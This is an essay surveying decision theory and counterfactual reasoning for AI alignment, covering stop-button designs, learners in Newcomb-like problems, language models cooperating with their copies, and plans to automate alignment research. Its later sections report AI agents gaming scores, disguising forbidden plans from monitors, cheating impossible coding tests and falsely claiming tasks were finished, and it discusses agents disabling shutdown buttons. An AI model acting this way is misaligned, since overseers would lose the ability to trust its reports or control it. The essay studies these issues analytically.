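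The correction also works only if nobody predicts the model's choice. If someone who can predict it puts the prize in whichever box she expects the model to open, the model will find the prize every time. The supposedly deluded calculation then gives the right forecast, and the corrected one is wrong because it gives a probability of one half. This is a form of Newcomb's problem. Pearl's method easily corrects the mistake in the original case because everyone agrees that the model's choice is unrelated to where the prize is.

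### What the designers have to be able to find

Designers have to know which part of a planning world to change. This is easy in a diagram they drew themselves but may be hard in a learned model, which Holtman accepts may be almost a black box. His stop button can still work in that case, because the stopping code is outside the learned model and the designers can leave that code out of the planning world. They still need a way to connect the model's predictions to the sensor readings that determine the reward.

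LCDT requires much more, because every agent needs a label. If the model represents a person as many cells, none of them labelled as an agent, the LCDT agent can deceive her as freely as an ordinary agent could. Holtman thought that even imperfect labels would prevent some manipulation. LCDT still replaces the problem of defining deception with that of defining an agent, which may be easier but isn't solved.

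Engineers can sometimes train the behavior they want without editing a model. By 2025, researchers had trained simple agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. They gave an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of one length, so it learned to choose at random between shorter and longer ones. They hope that a more advanced agent with such preferences would act as if nothing it did could change its chance of being shut down. In the earlier example, it would assume a one-half chance of a press whether or not it disabled the button. Disabling the button would then be worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4, and leaving it alone would be worth 5. The method worked well in simple agents, but that is limited evidence about agents that understand what the button is for.

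The boundary between the agent and the world raises a harder problem. Holtman's agents never plan with a model of their own decision-making. An action is just an input to the prediction function, so the agent can predict what would follow from taking the ten-dollar bill without first predicting whether its program would take it. This avoids the five-and-ten problem. But the agent might still learn about its own computer, perhaps by reading the design documents online. Its world model could then predict what the machine will do from the workings of the computer and ignore the action the agent is trying to evaluate. This model would fit the record perfectly, since the computer has always controlled the machine, but it would predict the same result for every option.

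Holtman responds by requiring predictions to be accurate for every combination of state and action, including those that never occurred. He expects that a preference for simple models and some random actions in the record will usually make the predictions this accurate. This is a sensible engineering approach, and it shows that a designer can do something about the problem without a theory of logical counterfactuals. But no test can cover every combination in a complicated world. Random actions also don't show how others would respond if the agent acted that way routinely, as in the case of the security guard.

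Designs like Holtman's have the most trouble with copies and predictors. Like CDT, these designs change the agent's action and hold fixed everything the action doesn't cause, so two identical agents in separate rooms would both defect. Holtman could fairly reply that this is no reason to give up a working stop button, and designers may not want their systems to cooperate with each other in this way. But the same treatment makes an agent pay the researcher who has released his virus, which gives him a reason to release it. Engineers could add a rule against paying, or keep the agent's code secret so that the researcher can't predict what it will do. If they intend to publish the code or run many copies, they also have to decide what each copy should assume about the others, and Holtman doesn't offer a method for deciding.

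## What trained systems learn about counterfactuals

Perhaps training will teach each copy of a system what to assume about the others, so nobody has to decide this. Language models learn to write grammatical sentences without engineers writing down the rules. If training produces good enough counterfactuals in the same way, alignment doesn't require a theory of them, although one might still be useful.

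Two versions of this idea have come up already. Dewey, who drew heavily on Christiano, wanted to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. The commenter on Leong's announcement who explained counterfactuals as operations on a world model would build the AGI first and then have it read the essays on Newcomb's problem, relying on the system's own ability to follow an argument rather than on people's guidance.

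### Learning to reason from people

Developers usually train a system on its results, and its reasoning develops as a by-product. Dewey proposed training the reasoning directly. The system could then reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people endorse. People don't know which decision theory is correct either, but they manage with rules of thumb and sanity checks, which a system could also learn. It could also learn to check with people when a situation was unfamiliar or when it doubted that they would approve of its reasoning.

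None of this requires imitating human judgment perfectly. Christiano considers a wide range of interpretations good enough, and that range would presumably include those of systems that are wrong about what their copies would do, as long as they ask before doing anything drastic.

Asking its owners protects a system less against someone who acts on a prediction, like the researcher with the virus. If the system always consults them before it pays, they face the same choice it did and may well tell it to pay, so the researcher still has a reason to release the virus. The owners can protect themselves only by settling on a policy beforehand and being known to stick to it. A system that has learned to reason like its owners is about as easy to exploit as they are.

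When a system is trained on approval, the overseer's decision theory also matters. According to the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld (2019), two decision theories guide an agent that tries to maximize an overseer's score. The agent uses one to choose its action, and the overseer uses the other to evaluate that action. Suppose the overseer never looks inside Newcomb's boxes and scores each choice by the payoff she expects from it. She will score taking one box higher if she follows EDT, and taking both higher if she follows CDT. An agent that tries only to maximize its score will do what her theory recommends, even if it has no view of its own about the problem. Since people split almost evenly on Newcomb's problem, what the agent learns could depend on who scores it.

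Dewey was confident in this approach but not certain. He thought a system far more powerful than people might be much harder to align if its rules of reasoning were learned rather than formally specified. He also thought it possible, though unlikely, that some parts of MIRI's program, such as the theory of logical uncertainty, would be necessary to make learned reasoning reliable. In that case, his alternative would depend on the theory it was meant to replace.

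### What a capable agent must have learned

There is now a mathematical argument that training gives an agent what it needs to handle ordinary counterfactuals. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that if an agent keeps making good decisions when its environment changes in a large enough variety of ways, it must have learned a causal model of that environment. The result holds for any training method and any internal design.

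The barometer, with low pressure on 20 per cent of days as before, shows how the proof works. Suppose an agent bets on whether there will be a storm, and we tell it that one of two things has happened. With probability q, somebody has forced the mercury down by hand. Otherwise, somebody has used a machine that always makes a storm. If the agent knows that mercury doesn't affect the weather, it works out the chance of a storm as

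$$0.2q + (1 - q) = 1 - 0.8q$$

and bets on a storm until q passes 0.625, where this chance falls below one half. An agent that believed falling mercury brings storms would bet on a storm for every value of q. So the point at which the agent changes its bet reveals what it expects from the intervention. Richens and Everitt show that if an agent bets optimally under every mixture of this kind, its switching points determine the complete causal model of everything that affects its payoff, including variables it never observes. (There are exceptions, but only for environments with very finely tuned probabilities.) If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, one can recover an approximate model, which may lack some weak causal links.

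A companion result covers agents that act on their surroundings over many steps. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that people can give many different goals, each a sequence of up to n smaller goals. Let δ be its failure rate, so that its chance of reaching any such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Then anyone who can observe which action the agent picks for each goal can work out the probability P of any one-step change in the environment, with an error of at most

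$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For example, if an agent achieves goals with 101 parts at least half as often as the best possible agent would, an observer can use its choices to estimate the probability of a fifty-fifty event to within 0.1. The observer offers the agent goals that it can reach in either of two incompatible ways. Its choice shows which way is more likely to succeed, and enough of these choices give the estimate.

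Richens and colleagues tested this in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and it became more accurate as the agents learned to reach longer goals. But an agent that optimizes only for the next step can do its task perfectly without learning any of these probabilities.

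These theorems support the case for doing without a theory, at least for simple causal cases like umbrellas and barometers. A system that copes well with enough changes must already have learned about interventions, so nobody has to explain them to it. But the theorems don't guarantee that any particular training method produces such a system. Richens and Everitt point out that if the direction of causation can't be inferred from the training data, an agent can't learn the causal model and so can't adapt. An agent can also reach every goal, as the later paper defines goals, without knowing whether one feature of a state influences another feature of the same state.

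Neither theorem covers predictors or copies. In the 2024 theorem, the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, as with a bet on the weather. Richens and Everitt expect they could relax this assumption, but the changes they consider never alter the agent's own decision. In the 2025 theorem, the agent sees the whole state of the environment, which rules out Newcomb's opaque box. The probability of what happens next also depends only on the current state and the action, but with Newcomb's predictor it depends on what kind of agent is acting.

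A perfect causal model wouldn't settle Newcomb's problem, because followers of CDT and FDT can agree on every causal fact about the boxes and still disagree about which facts to hold fixed.

### Learners in Newcomb-like environments

Suppose a self-driving car chooses at random each morning between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same way every day. In this experiment, careful driving prevents many accidents and makes journeys slightly longer. The manufacturer then sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully. Other drivers learn that these cars give way and start cutting them off. Journeys become much longer than they were with careful driving in the experiment, and some of the gain in safety disappears.

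*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to introduce environments that respond to an agent's policy as well as to its actions. The paper studies learners that keep a running estimate of each action's reward, usually take the action with the highest estimate, and explore less and less over time.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability x with which the learner takes one box, and she fills the other box with that same probability. The rewards are scaled down, so that the full box holds 10 and the transparent one holds 5. On average, the learner then gets

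$$\text{one box: } 10x \qquad \text{both boxes: } 5 + 10x \qquad \text{the policy as a whole: } 5 + 5x$$

The best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10 every time. But whether or not the predictor has filled the box, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. A learner that has been taking one box and occasionally tries taking both earns 15 when it does, so it starts to take both more often. The predictor then fills the box less often, and the learner ends up taking both boxes and earning 5.

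Bell and colleagues prove more generally that if such a learner keeps exploring and settles on a policy, every action it takes under that policy must be the best one, given that it has that policy. Philosophers call such a policy ratifiable. Taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy in this version of Newcomb's problem, so a learner of this type that keeps exploring cannot settle on the better policy of taking one box. A learner that stops exploring early enough could keep taking one box. Exploration stops a simple learner from settling for the five-dollar bill, but here it leads the learner away from the better policy, for much the same reason that it misled the applicant for the security guard job.

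The outcome depends on what the predictor predicts. If she foresees the learner's actual choice with some fixed accuracy, even when it is exploring, the box is usually full when the learner takes only that box and usually empty when it takes both. The learner picks up this pattern from its record and learns to take one box. Bell and colleagues consider their own version more realistic for AI, because a program can make each choice look random to an observer while anyone with its source code can work out the probabilities. They also cite work on learners that assign values to whole policies instead of single actions. These learners end up with the policy that gets the highest reward. So a developer who picks one of these methods may unknowingly pick something like a decision theory too.

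Some learners never settle on a policy. In an old puzzle, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death will wait in whichever city he expects the man to choose. The man's best policy is to toss a fair coin, which gives him an even chance of survival. A learner that nearly always takes the action it currently rates highest can't settle on a coin toss. It stays in Damascus until its record there shows that this usually goes badly, then flees to Aleppo until that goes badly too. Another common kind of learner chooses at random but favors the actions that have done better, and it often finds the right mixture. Bell and colleagues ran it at least 20,000 times at each of many settings on a variant in which meeting Death in Aleppo is only half as bad as meeting him in Damascus. It reliably learned to go to Aleppo two times in three, which is the best policy, as long as its choices became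 less random slowly enough. They also constructed a problem with three actions and proved that even this learner never settles on a policy for it.

Bell and colleagues still see some hope for ordinary learning. They think most real situations are only partly Newcomb-like, since what happens to a self-driving car, for example, depends mostly on what the car does and not on its reputation. They also found problems where ordinary learning does well. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows the learner's policy, some learners correctly end up playing each move a third of the time. But these results are all about simple learners. Bell and colleagues left other methods for later work, including those that adjust a policy directly, as much of language model training does.

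*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) goes further, with environments that keep a copy of the agent and can train it on any history. For instance, an environment can train the copy on the agent's real history with every reward changed to zero, which shows what the agent would have done if it had never been rewarded. A computer can simply calculate this counterfactual, because only the program's input changes.

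Another response is to build a different kind of learner. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies Kosoy and Appel's approach, in which agents plan for the worst case, to reinforcement learning. This may be a good idea, but it brings theory back into the design.

### What language models say about Newcomb's problem

Language models come close to the experiment that the commenter proposed, because their training text almost certainly includes many of the essays on Newcomb's problem. A model might understand what each decision theory recommends, state a preference for one, or act in accordance with one, but doing any of these doesn't guarantee that it will do the others.

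The main test of understanding is DTBench, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes it as 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, most written by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 have correct answers, such as questions about what a given theory implies in a given case. Random guessing scores 40 per cent on these, and a perfect reasoner should score close to 100 per cent, because a second expert checked every answer. The other 130 are about attitudes, such as whether the model would recommend taking one box, and have no official right answer.

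In December 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues reported that models that understood decision theory better were more likely to recommend one box, as were models that did better on general tests of ability. More recent models seem to continue the trend. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7, in which greater ability again went together with attitudes more favorable to EDT. Informal experiments on LessWrong also fit this trend. In June 2025, one person tried the then-current models and found that they all took one box. Another person repeated this in early 2026, added the smoking lesion, and reported that all the major models took one box and smoked, which is the combination FDT recommends. When researchers later asked two leading models of 2026, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which decision theory was correct, each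 chose FDT 100 times out of 100.

It is unclear whether this result supports one-boxing. More capable models may be better at recognizing good arguments, or they may be better at reproducing the answer usually given by the people who write most about Newcomb's problem. Most of that writing is on forums where one-boxing is popular, and models trained on a survey of philosophers' views might have learned a different answer. One could separate these explanations by training a model on text that excludes the essays about the problem and seeing which answer it gives.

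It is also hard to measure a model's attitudes. One question in the benchmark is whether an AI assistant must warn its user when it notices that a program she has written will produce an agent closer to CDT than to EDT. Claude Opus 4.7 answered no all four times. The benchmark counts this as favoring CDT, but someone could easily prefer EDT and still think the assistant has no duty to warn her.

### What they do when they meet a copy

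How models treat one another matters more, and it now comes up often. Kundu and colleagues note that when AI agents trade, bid or negotiate, the same family of models often runs on both sides, because most users pick from the few most capable models. Even models from different companies make similar mistakes and strategic choices. Exact copies are less common because they require the same model, compression, software and instructions. More often, an agent has evidence only that the other is very similar to it.

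To see what models make of this, Kundu and colleagues gave nine of them a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, from 0 to 100 per cent. They collected ten decisions from each model at each level. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every recent model defected essentially every time. With a similarity score, the models behaved very differently from one another:

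| Model | Response to the similarity score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | always defect at 0 per cent, and reach full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent |
| GPT 5.4 mini | defects at every level, including 100 per cent |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | cooperates most at 80 per cent similarity (70 per cent of the time), then less, down to never |
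| GPT-4o (2024) | mixes both moves at every level, with slightly more cooperation as similarity rises |

The models usually explained their cooperation as self-interest rather than kindness. In their written reasoning, they often argued that two similar players would probably make the same choice, so each would do better by cooperating. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as separate and beyond its control, as CDT does, so it saw no reason to cooperate with a player exactly like itself.

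Models that accepted the argument still had to decide what the other player would do if it *didn't* make the same choice. Most often they assumed that it would defect, but a few assumed that it would do the opposite of whatever they did. With the payoffs used earlier for the prisoner's dilemma and a 60 per cent chance of matching, this assumption determines the right move:

| If the other player doesn't match, it... | Cooperating is worth | Defecting is worth |
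|---|---|---|
| defects | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2 | 1 |
| does the opposite | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 |

The score doesn't show which assumption is correct. "60 per cent similar" measures how often two players have agreed in the past, and the models had to infer from it what the other player would do if they themselves acted differently. Demski and Garrabrant left this problem of partial correlation open, and the models had no agreed solution to it either.

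Kundu and colleagues built a theory around the more common assumption. Suppose everyone is playing some strategy, and each player expects that if she switched to another, each of the others would make the same switch with probability b and otherwise stay put. The original strategy is stable if nobody expects to gain by switching. When b is 0, a stable strategy is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, where each player treats the others' choices as fixed. When b is 1, the only stable strategies are those that are best for everyone when everyone plays them. With the payoffs above, defection is stable when b is below one half, and cooperation is stable when b is above one half. The theory describes the behavior of several of the models well, but it doesn't explain where b comes from.

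Some results are hard to count as good reasoning under any theory. Three models cooperated part of the time when they were told only that a score existed but wasn't available. Some cooperated much less when the instructions described the same information as a measure of difference instead of similarity. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that represented only random noise. When models read another model's reasoning and judged the similarity themselves, they regularly concluded that the two were very similar. That made them cooperate more reliably, which is good if they are right, but an opponent that had learned to sound like them could easily exploit them.

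The games involved no real money, and ten decisions per setting is a small sample. Still, the experiment is evidence against the hope that training on roughly the same text will lead all models to the same workable way of treating their copies. It doesn't show that the models that cooperated are better aligned, since developers won't always want copies to cooperate.

Rewards can also change what a model has learned from reading. In 2026, researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on 32 versions of a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. When both copies cooperate, each gets 1, and when both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. The researchers sampled 16 answers at a time, scored each by how well it would do on average against the rest of the group, and reinforced the answers that beat the group's average. If a fraction c of the group cooperates, the scores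 are approximately

$$\text{cooperate: } c - (1 - c) = 2c - 1 \qquad \text{defect: } 2c \qquad \text{group average: } c$$

Defecting always scores 1 more than cooperating, so training reinforces it, even though the group's average score falls from 1 to 0 as cooperation disappears. Kimi's behavior developed as the simple learners' did in Newcomb's problem, and for the same reason. The training compared individual answers with each other while holding the rest of the group fixed.

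Training on the game also changed Kimi's answers to questions about decision theory, although nobody had asked it to change them. After 70 rounds, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On the benchmark's 130 attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. The researchers designed the experiment to produce this effect with as few resources as possible, and they don't know how large it would be in the training companies actually use, or how easily other training would reverse it. One reader, who generally prefers FDT, thought that even FDT should probably recommend defecting in this setting, in which case Kimi hadn't learned a worse way to play the game.

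After training, Kimi could still reproduce the essays' argument for cooperating with its copies, but whether its answers agreed with that argument depended on how the question was phrased. When the researchers asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a copy in a prisoner's dilemma, Kimi answered yes in 0 of 20 attempts before training and 18 of 20 afterwards. When they asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behavior in the same game, it answered no every time, both before and after training, and usually reasoned to the conclusion that cooperation is rational.

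## Leaving the problem to later AI systems

One popular plan is for developers to build the first powerful AI systems without a theory of counterfactuals and then use those systems to find one. People who favor the plan may agree that someone will eventually need the theory, but they deny that anyone needs it before building those systems. The plan faces a difficulty, because seventy rounds of training on one game changed which decision theory Kimi called correct.

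### Shah's order of work

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, outlined such a plan in a discussion of Bensinger's comment on why MIRI studies decision theory. (He is the critic who doubted that logical induction would help anyone understand AlphaGo.) Shah found it plausible that aligning systems *much* more powerful than people requires the kind of understanding that agent foundations seeks, though he found the opposite plausible too. He expected events to go in this order:

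1. The first powerful AI systems will not be much more powerful than people.
2. Direct work on aligning machine learning will be enough to make those systems safe, even though they could in principle cause an existential catastrophe.
3. People will use the systems to help solve agent foundations.
4. They will do this before they build anything far more powerful.

Shah suspected that his main disagreement with MIRI was about the first two steps.

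The second step doesn't require systems that reason perfectly about counterfactuals. A system that does research inside a laboratory is less exposed to the man with the virus than one that manages a fund, and its developers can retrain it if it goes wrong. But a laboratory would run many copies of the system. If some copies check the work of others, how they reason about each other matters, and today's models reason about their copies in very different ways. So even Shah's plan needs a workable way for copies to reason about each other before people hand over any research, though later research could correct that method.

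The fourth step depends on what developers do. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) describes one feedback loop in which AI systems speed up research that makes AI more capable, and another in which they speed up research that makes it safe. If the first loop is under way while safety research still depends on slow and scarce human experts, the experts will probably run out of time. Carlsmith therefore thinks the plan also needs developers to hold back on capabilities, and he isn't confident they will do so for long.

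Extra workers also help less with some problems than with others. Ten thousand copies of a model can run ten thousand experiments at once, but in theoretical work each new concept may depend on the one before it. If researchers have to replace a field's basic concepts several times before they can solve a problem, adding more people won't let them skip the earlier steps. This is a strong objection to relying on a late rush of human researchers, but a weaker one to relying on AI researchers, since each of them might also think much faster than a person.

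Carlsmith argues that the indirect route is at least as promising as the direct one. Building a system that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. So if people could build an aligned superintelligence without help, they could also build the research system, and then use the far greater labor it provides to align a superintelligence. This seems right, but it only compares the two routes, and both could fail.

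### Handing over a task that nobody understands

Soares and Fallenstein chose the topics in their 2014 agenda partly because they thought people could not safely delegate them to machines. One of their reasons was that people can't safely give any research problem to a highly intelligent system that has an incentive to deceive them, including the problem of how to remove that incentive. By contrast, a capable automated engineer could improve computer vision even if its own vision were poor, because poor vision gives it no reason to hide anything.

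Their other reason applies even to an honest system. They think it is risky to delegate a crucial task before understanding exactly what the task is. For example, someone who understands ideal Bayesian inference could ask a machine for better and better approximations to it, but someone who doesn't know probability theory could only ask for "good ways to revise how confident you are about claims" and would have a much harder time getting what they wanted.

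Weather forecasting shows what could go wrong. Suppose developers who know no probability theory ask a machine for a number between 0 and 1 each day, and penalize it by the distance between its number and the outcome, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. On a day when the machine thinks rain is 70 per cent likely, its expected penalties are

$$\text{says } 0.7:\; 0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42 \qquad \text{says } 1:\; 0.7 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.3$$

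Suppose a machine thinks an event is 70% likely, and its developers penalize it by the distance between the probability it states and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Its expected penalty is 0.42 if it says 0.7 and 0.3 if it says 1, so it does better by claiming to be certain. If the developers square the distance instead, the expected penalty is 0.21 for saying 0.7 and 0.3 for saying 1, so the machine does better by reporting what it believes. The two penalties look equally sensible to anyone who hasn't studied the subject.

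Still, people could have noticed this mistake without the theory. It rains on about seven of every ten such days, and a machine that is always certain would be wrong on the other three. Developers could try different penalties until the forecasts looked reasonable.

Developers can't get this kind of correction for counterfactuals, because nobody observes what would have happened if a program had returned something else. They could score decision rules by their results in a simulated Newcomb's problem, but the result depends on how they score it. One-boxing wins by $979,000 if they compare the average winnings of different agents, while two-boxing wins by $1,000 if they compare what an agent gets with what she would have got from the same boxes by choosing differently. Choosing a score therefore more or less means choosing a theory, which makes the delegation argument stronger for counterfactuals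 than for the example Soares and Fallenstein used to illustrate it.

### Systems that repair their own reasoning

Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, doesn't want developers to wait for a definitive decision theory, because he doubts that people will produce one in the foreseeable future. But he thinks developers do need something from philosophy before they build a superintelligent system. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

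1. Any decision theory that people come up with may have a flaw. Other agents might exploit it, or it might negotiate badly or take too long to make a commitment.
2. Nobody can show that no flaws are left. There is no formal definition of a flaw in a decision theory, and if there were one, the definition might itself be flawed. People can only keep searching.
3. So a system that might become superintelligent has to be able to find and fix the flaws in its own way of making decisions.
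4. This is philosophical work, so the system has to be good at philosophy, and its designers have to know enough about what good philosophy is to build such a system.

Wei Dai calls the subject of the last step metaphilosophy. He would rather have a superintelligent system use its computing power for philosophy than for carrying out any particular decision theory, at least until the philosophy recommends otherwise. The designers might specify an algorithm for doing philosophy. They might instead have the system consult human philosophers, without anyone understanding how philosophers do it. Or they might understand part of the process and have the system learn the rest from philosophers' work.

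A commenter objected that a system able to repair its decision theory sounds like another definitive solution to decision theory. Wei Dai agreed that it would be one, but thought a solution would be easier to reach this way, just as someone who has to factor a very large number does better to look for a factoring algorithm than to try divisors.

The same commenter asked how anyone could trust a system to repair itself if they couldn't verify that it was free of flaws. The commenter would accept a system that would fix its weaknesses within a hundred years and probably wouldn't meet anyone who exploited them before then, but saw no reason to give up on checking it at the start. Wei Dai answered that no amount of checking could be conclusive. He accepted that this also applies to a system's philosophy, but guessed that flaws there would matter less, because good philosophy probably has a bigger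 "basin of attraction".

A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a process of correction ends up in the same place. The equation x³ = x has three solutions, −1, 0 and 1. Newton's method for solving it starts with a guess and repeatedly replaces it:

$$x \;\rightarrow\; \frac{2x^3}{3x^2 - 1}$$

A guess of 0.4 becomes about −0.25, then about 0.04, and soon settles at 0. A guess of 0.5 goes straight to −1 and stays there. If we wanted the solution 0, the second run has failed, even though every step followed the rule and −1 does solve the equation. A system that improves its own reasoning could similarly settle on a bad answer without appearing to break down.

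Wei Dai's evidence is that people don't seem to use a decision theory that would lead them to the correct one, but their ways of doing philosophy plausibly would lead them to the correct ways of doing it. The stolen code example fits the first claim, because causal decision theory (CDT) gives a system that follows it no reason to make itself immune. Such a system might get further if it could also evaluate whether CDT is right, as people do, instead of only applying it.

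The second half is harder to support. Philosophers have argued about Newcomb's problem since 1969 without agreeing, and we can't know that human philosophy is heading for the truth without knowing where it is heading. Wei Dai's word "plausibly" seems about as strong as the evidence allows. Another commenter objected that the plan is circular, because people would need the answer to make the AI system safe before they could rely on it to find that answer. Wei Dai replied that he saw no feasible way around this except a worldwide agreement not to build AGI until people had studied its safety exhaustively, which he would have liked but did not expect. He thought the results would be disastrous if machines sped up every kind of work except philosophy.

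In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, written a year after his essay on automating research, Carlsmith reached a similar view of what developers need. AI systems will have to extend concepts such as honesty and manipulation to situations that no person has considered, without people there to answer each question. Carlsmith wants the systems to reason towards conclusions that people would endorse on reflection, and he allows that these conclusions may depend on what people happen to be like. This suits someone who doubts there is a single correct theory of counterfactuals. But if people would still disagree about Newcomb's problem after reflection, a system that imitates their reflection has to choose which people to imitate.

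### What automated researchers can do so far

Some of the work on counterfactuals would be easy to hand over to AI systems. *Troll Bridge* left out the proof of its result about logical induction. An AI system could write that proof in a formal language, and a proof assistant, a program that checks each line, could confirm it. The proof of an impossibility theorem like Arrow's could be checked the same way, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls such tasks "crisp", meaning that people can verify success and experts reliably agree on it. The paper also notes that AI systems have produced convincing proofs that were false, which is why the checking matters.

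Some alignment research is nearly as easy to check. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set teams of five AI agents to work on ten known faults in small language models, such as saying things the model knows to be false or giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It read the literature, wrote up a method, trained the small model for about half an hour, and received a score from three to five benchmarks. The team repeated this for up to 48 hours and shared what it found. If c is the fraction of the distance to a perfect result that a method covers on one benchmark, the score over n benchmarks is

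$$(c_1 \times c_2 \times \dots \times c_n)^{1/n}$$

so a method that covers 40 per cent of the distance on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero.

For all ten faults, the best-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents didn't know about. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the researchers' best on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and because the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores, as Chen and colleagues point out.

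Another of their experiments is closer to what Shah had in mind. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Opus scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten faults. The released version of Opus, with all of Anthropic's alignment training, scores 72 per cent. By this measure, a weaker system had done much of the work of aligning a stronger one. But Sonnet was trying to raise Opus's score on this audit, and the audit covers only faults people already knew about.

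Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, and in 8 an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed its proposals. The monitors enforced written rules and could read the agents' reasoning. Chen and colleagues warn that these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and that the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

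Agents have done much worse when they had to judge for themselves whether they had answered a question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6.

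The agents understood the questions and proposed directions much like the ones the authors had taken. They then tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, got weak negative results and presented them as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. AI reviewers kept telling them that the work wasn't good enough, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of the money unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two studies with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, the agent failed in nearly all the same ways.

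Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. Newer models may also do better, so these results are weak evidence of what agents will be able to do in a few years. But research on counterfactuals needs the judgment that these agents lacked. Someone has to notice that the chicken rule has only moved the problem and that a new approach is needed, and an agent that responds to criticism by adding caveats would probably keep patching the rule.

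### Questions without an agreed check

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. They may only check whether a number went up, as in most of the experiments by Chen and colleagues, or they may check whether a result fits the data or a proof is correct. He thinks people are good at both. Conceptual research is the hardest to evaluate, because no experiment or proof is available to settle the matter. His main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates, where people have a much poorer record of reaching agreement.

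Work on counterfactuals is partly mathematics and partly conceptual research. A machine can check a proof that a certain kind of agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, but it cannot check in this way whether taking one box is right, or whether an agent *ought* to cross the troll's bridge. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research* described a similar difference between capabilities and alignment research. Developers can ultimately measure progress in capabilities by things like revenue, but they must rely on human judgment, which may be faulty, to assess alignment. Automating alignment research may therefore be harder than automating capabilities research, no matter how much effort people put into it.

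Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that leaving alignment research to AI systems could lead to disaster even if those systems aren't plotting anything. If people reward research that convinces them, the errors that survive will tend to be the ones people are worst at noticing. Other sciences eventually correct such errors when predictions based on them fail. In alignment, people might not see a prediction fail until they have already released a dangerous system.

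Agreement among AI systems doing research would also be weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose each of ten studies has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10 per cent chance of being false, that chance is about 10 per cent. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI researchers to share many assumptions because they share weights and training data. So when two leading models both choose functional decision theory every time, their agreement should not be treated like agreement between independent experts. If training can shift a model's view of decision theory as it did Kimi's, developers might also change a research system's view by accident and then ask it which view is correct.

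Another danger is that if the skeptics are right and no theory handles every case, developers would be asking for something that doesn't exist, and an AI system might present a flawed theory as a solution. Bowkis and colleagues report that on coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of its attempts. People can easily catch this in code, but they would find it much harder to spot a flaw hidden in a definition within an elegant theory of counterfactuals.

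In response, Carlsmith proposes starting with work that people can check. Automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on how to supervise AI systems, such as testing whether a system that is honest about checkable questions stays honest about questions that can't be checked. People could then use the best methods on conceptual research. This seems the right order, but the last step is still an extrapolation. Carlsmith doubts that such methods could let ordinary online workers evaluate new research in string theory, and even experts may be as poorly placed to evaluate research on the foundations of decision theory.

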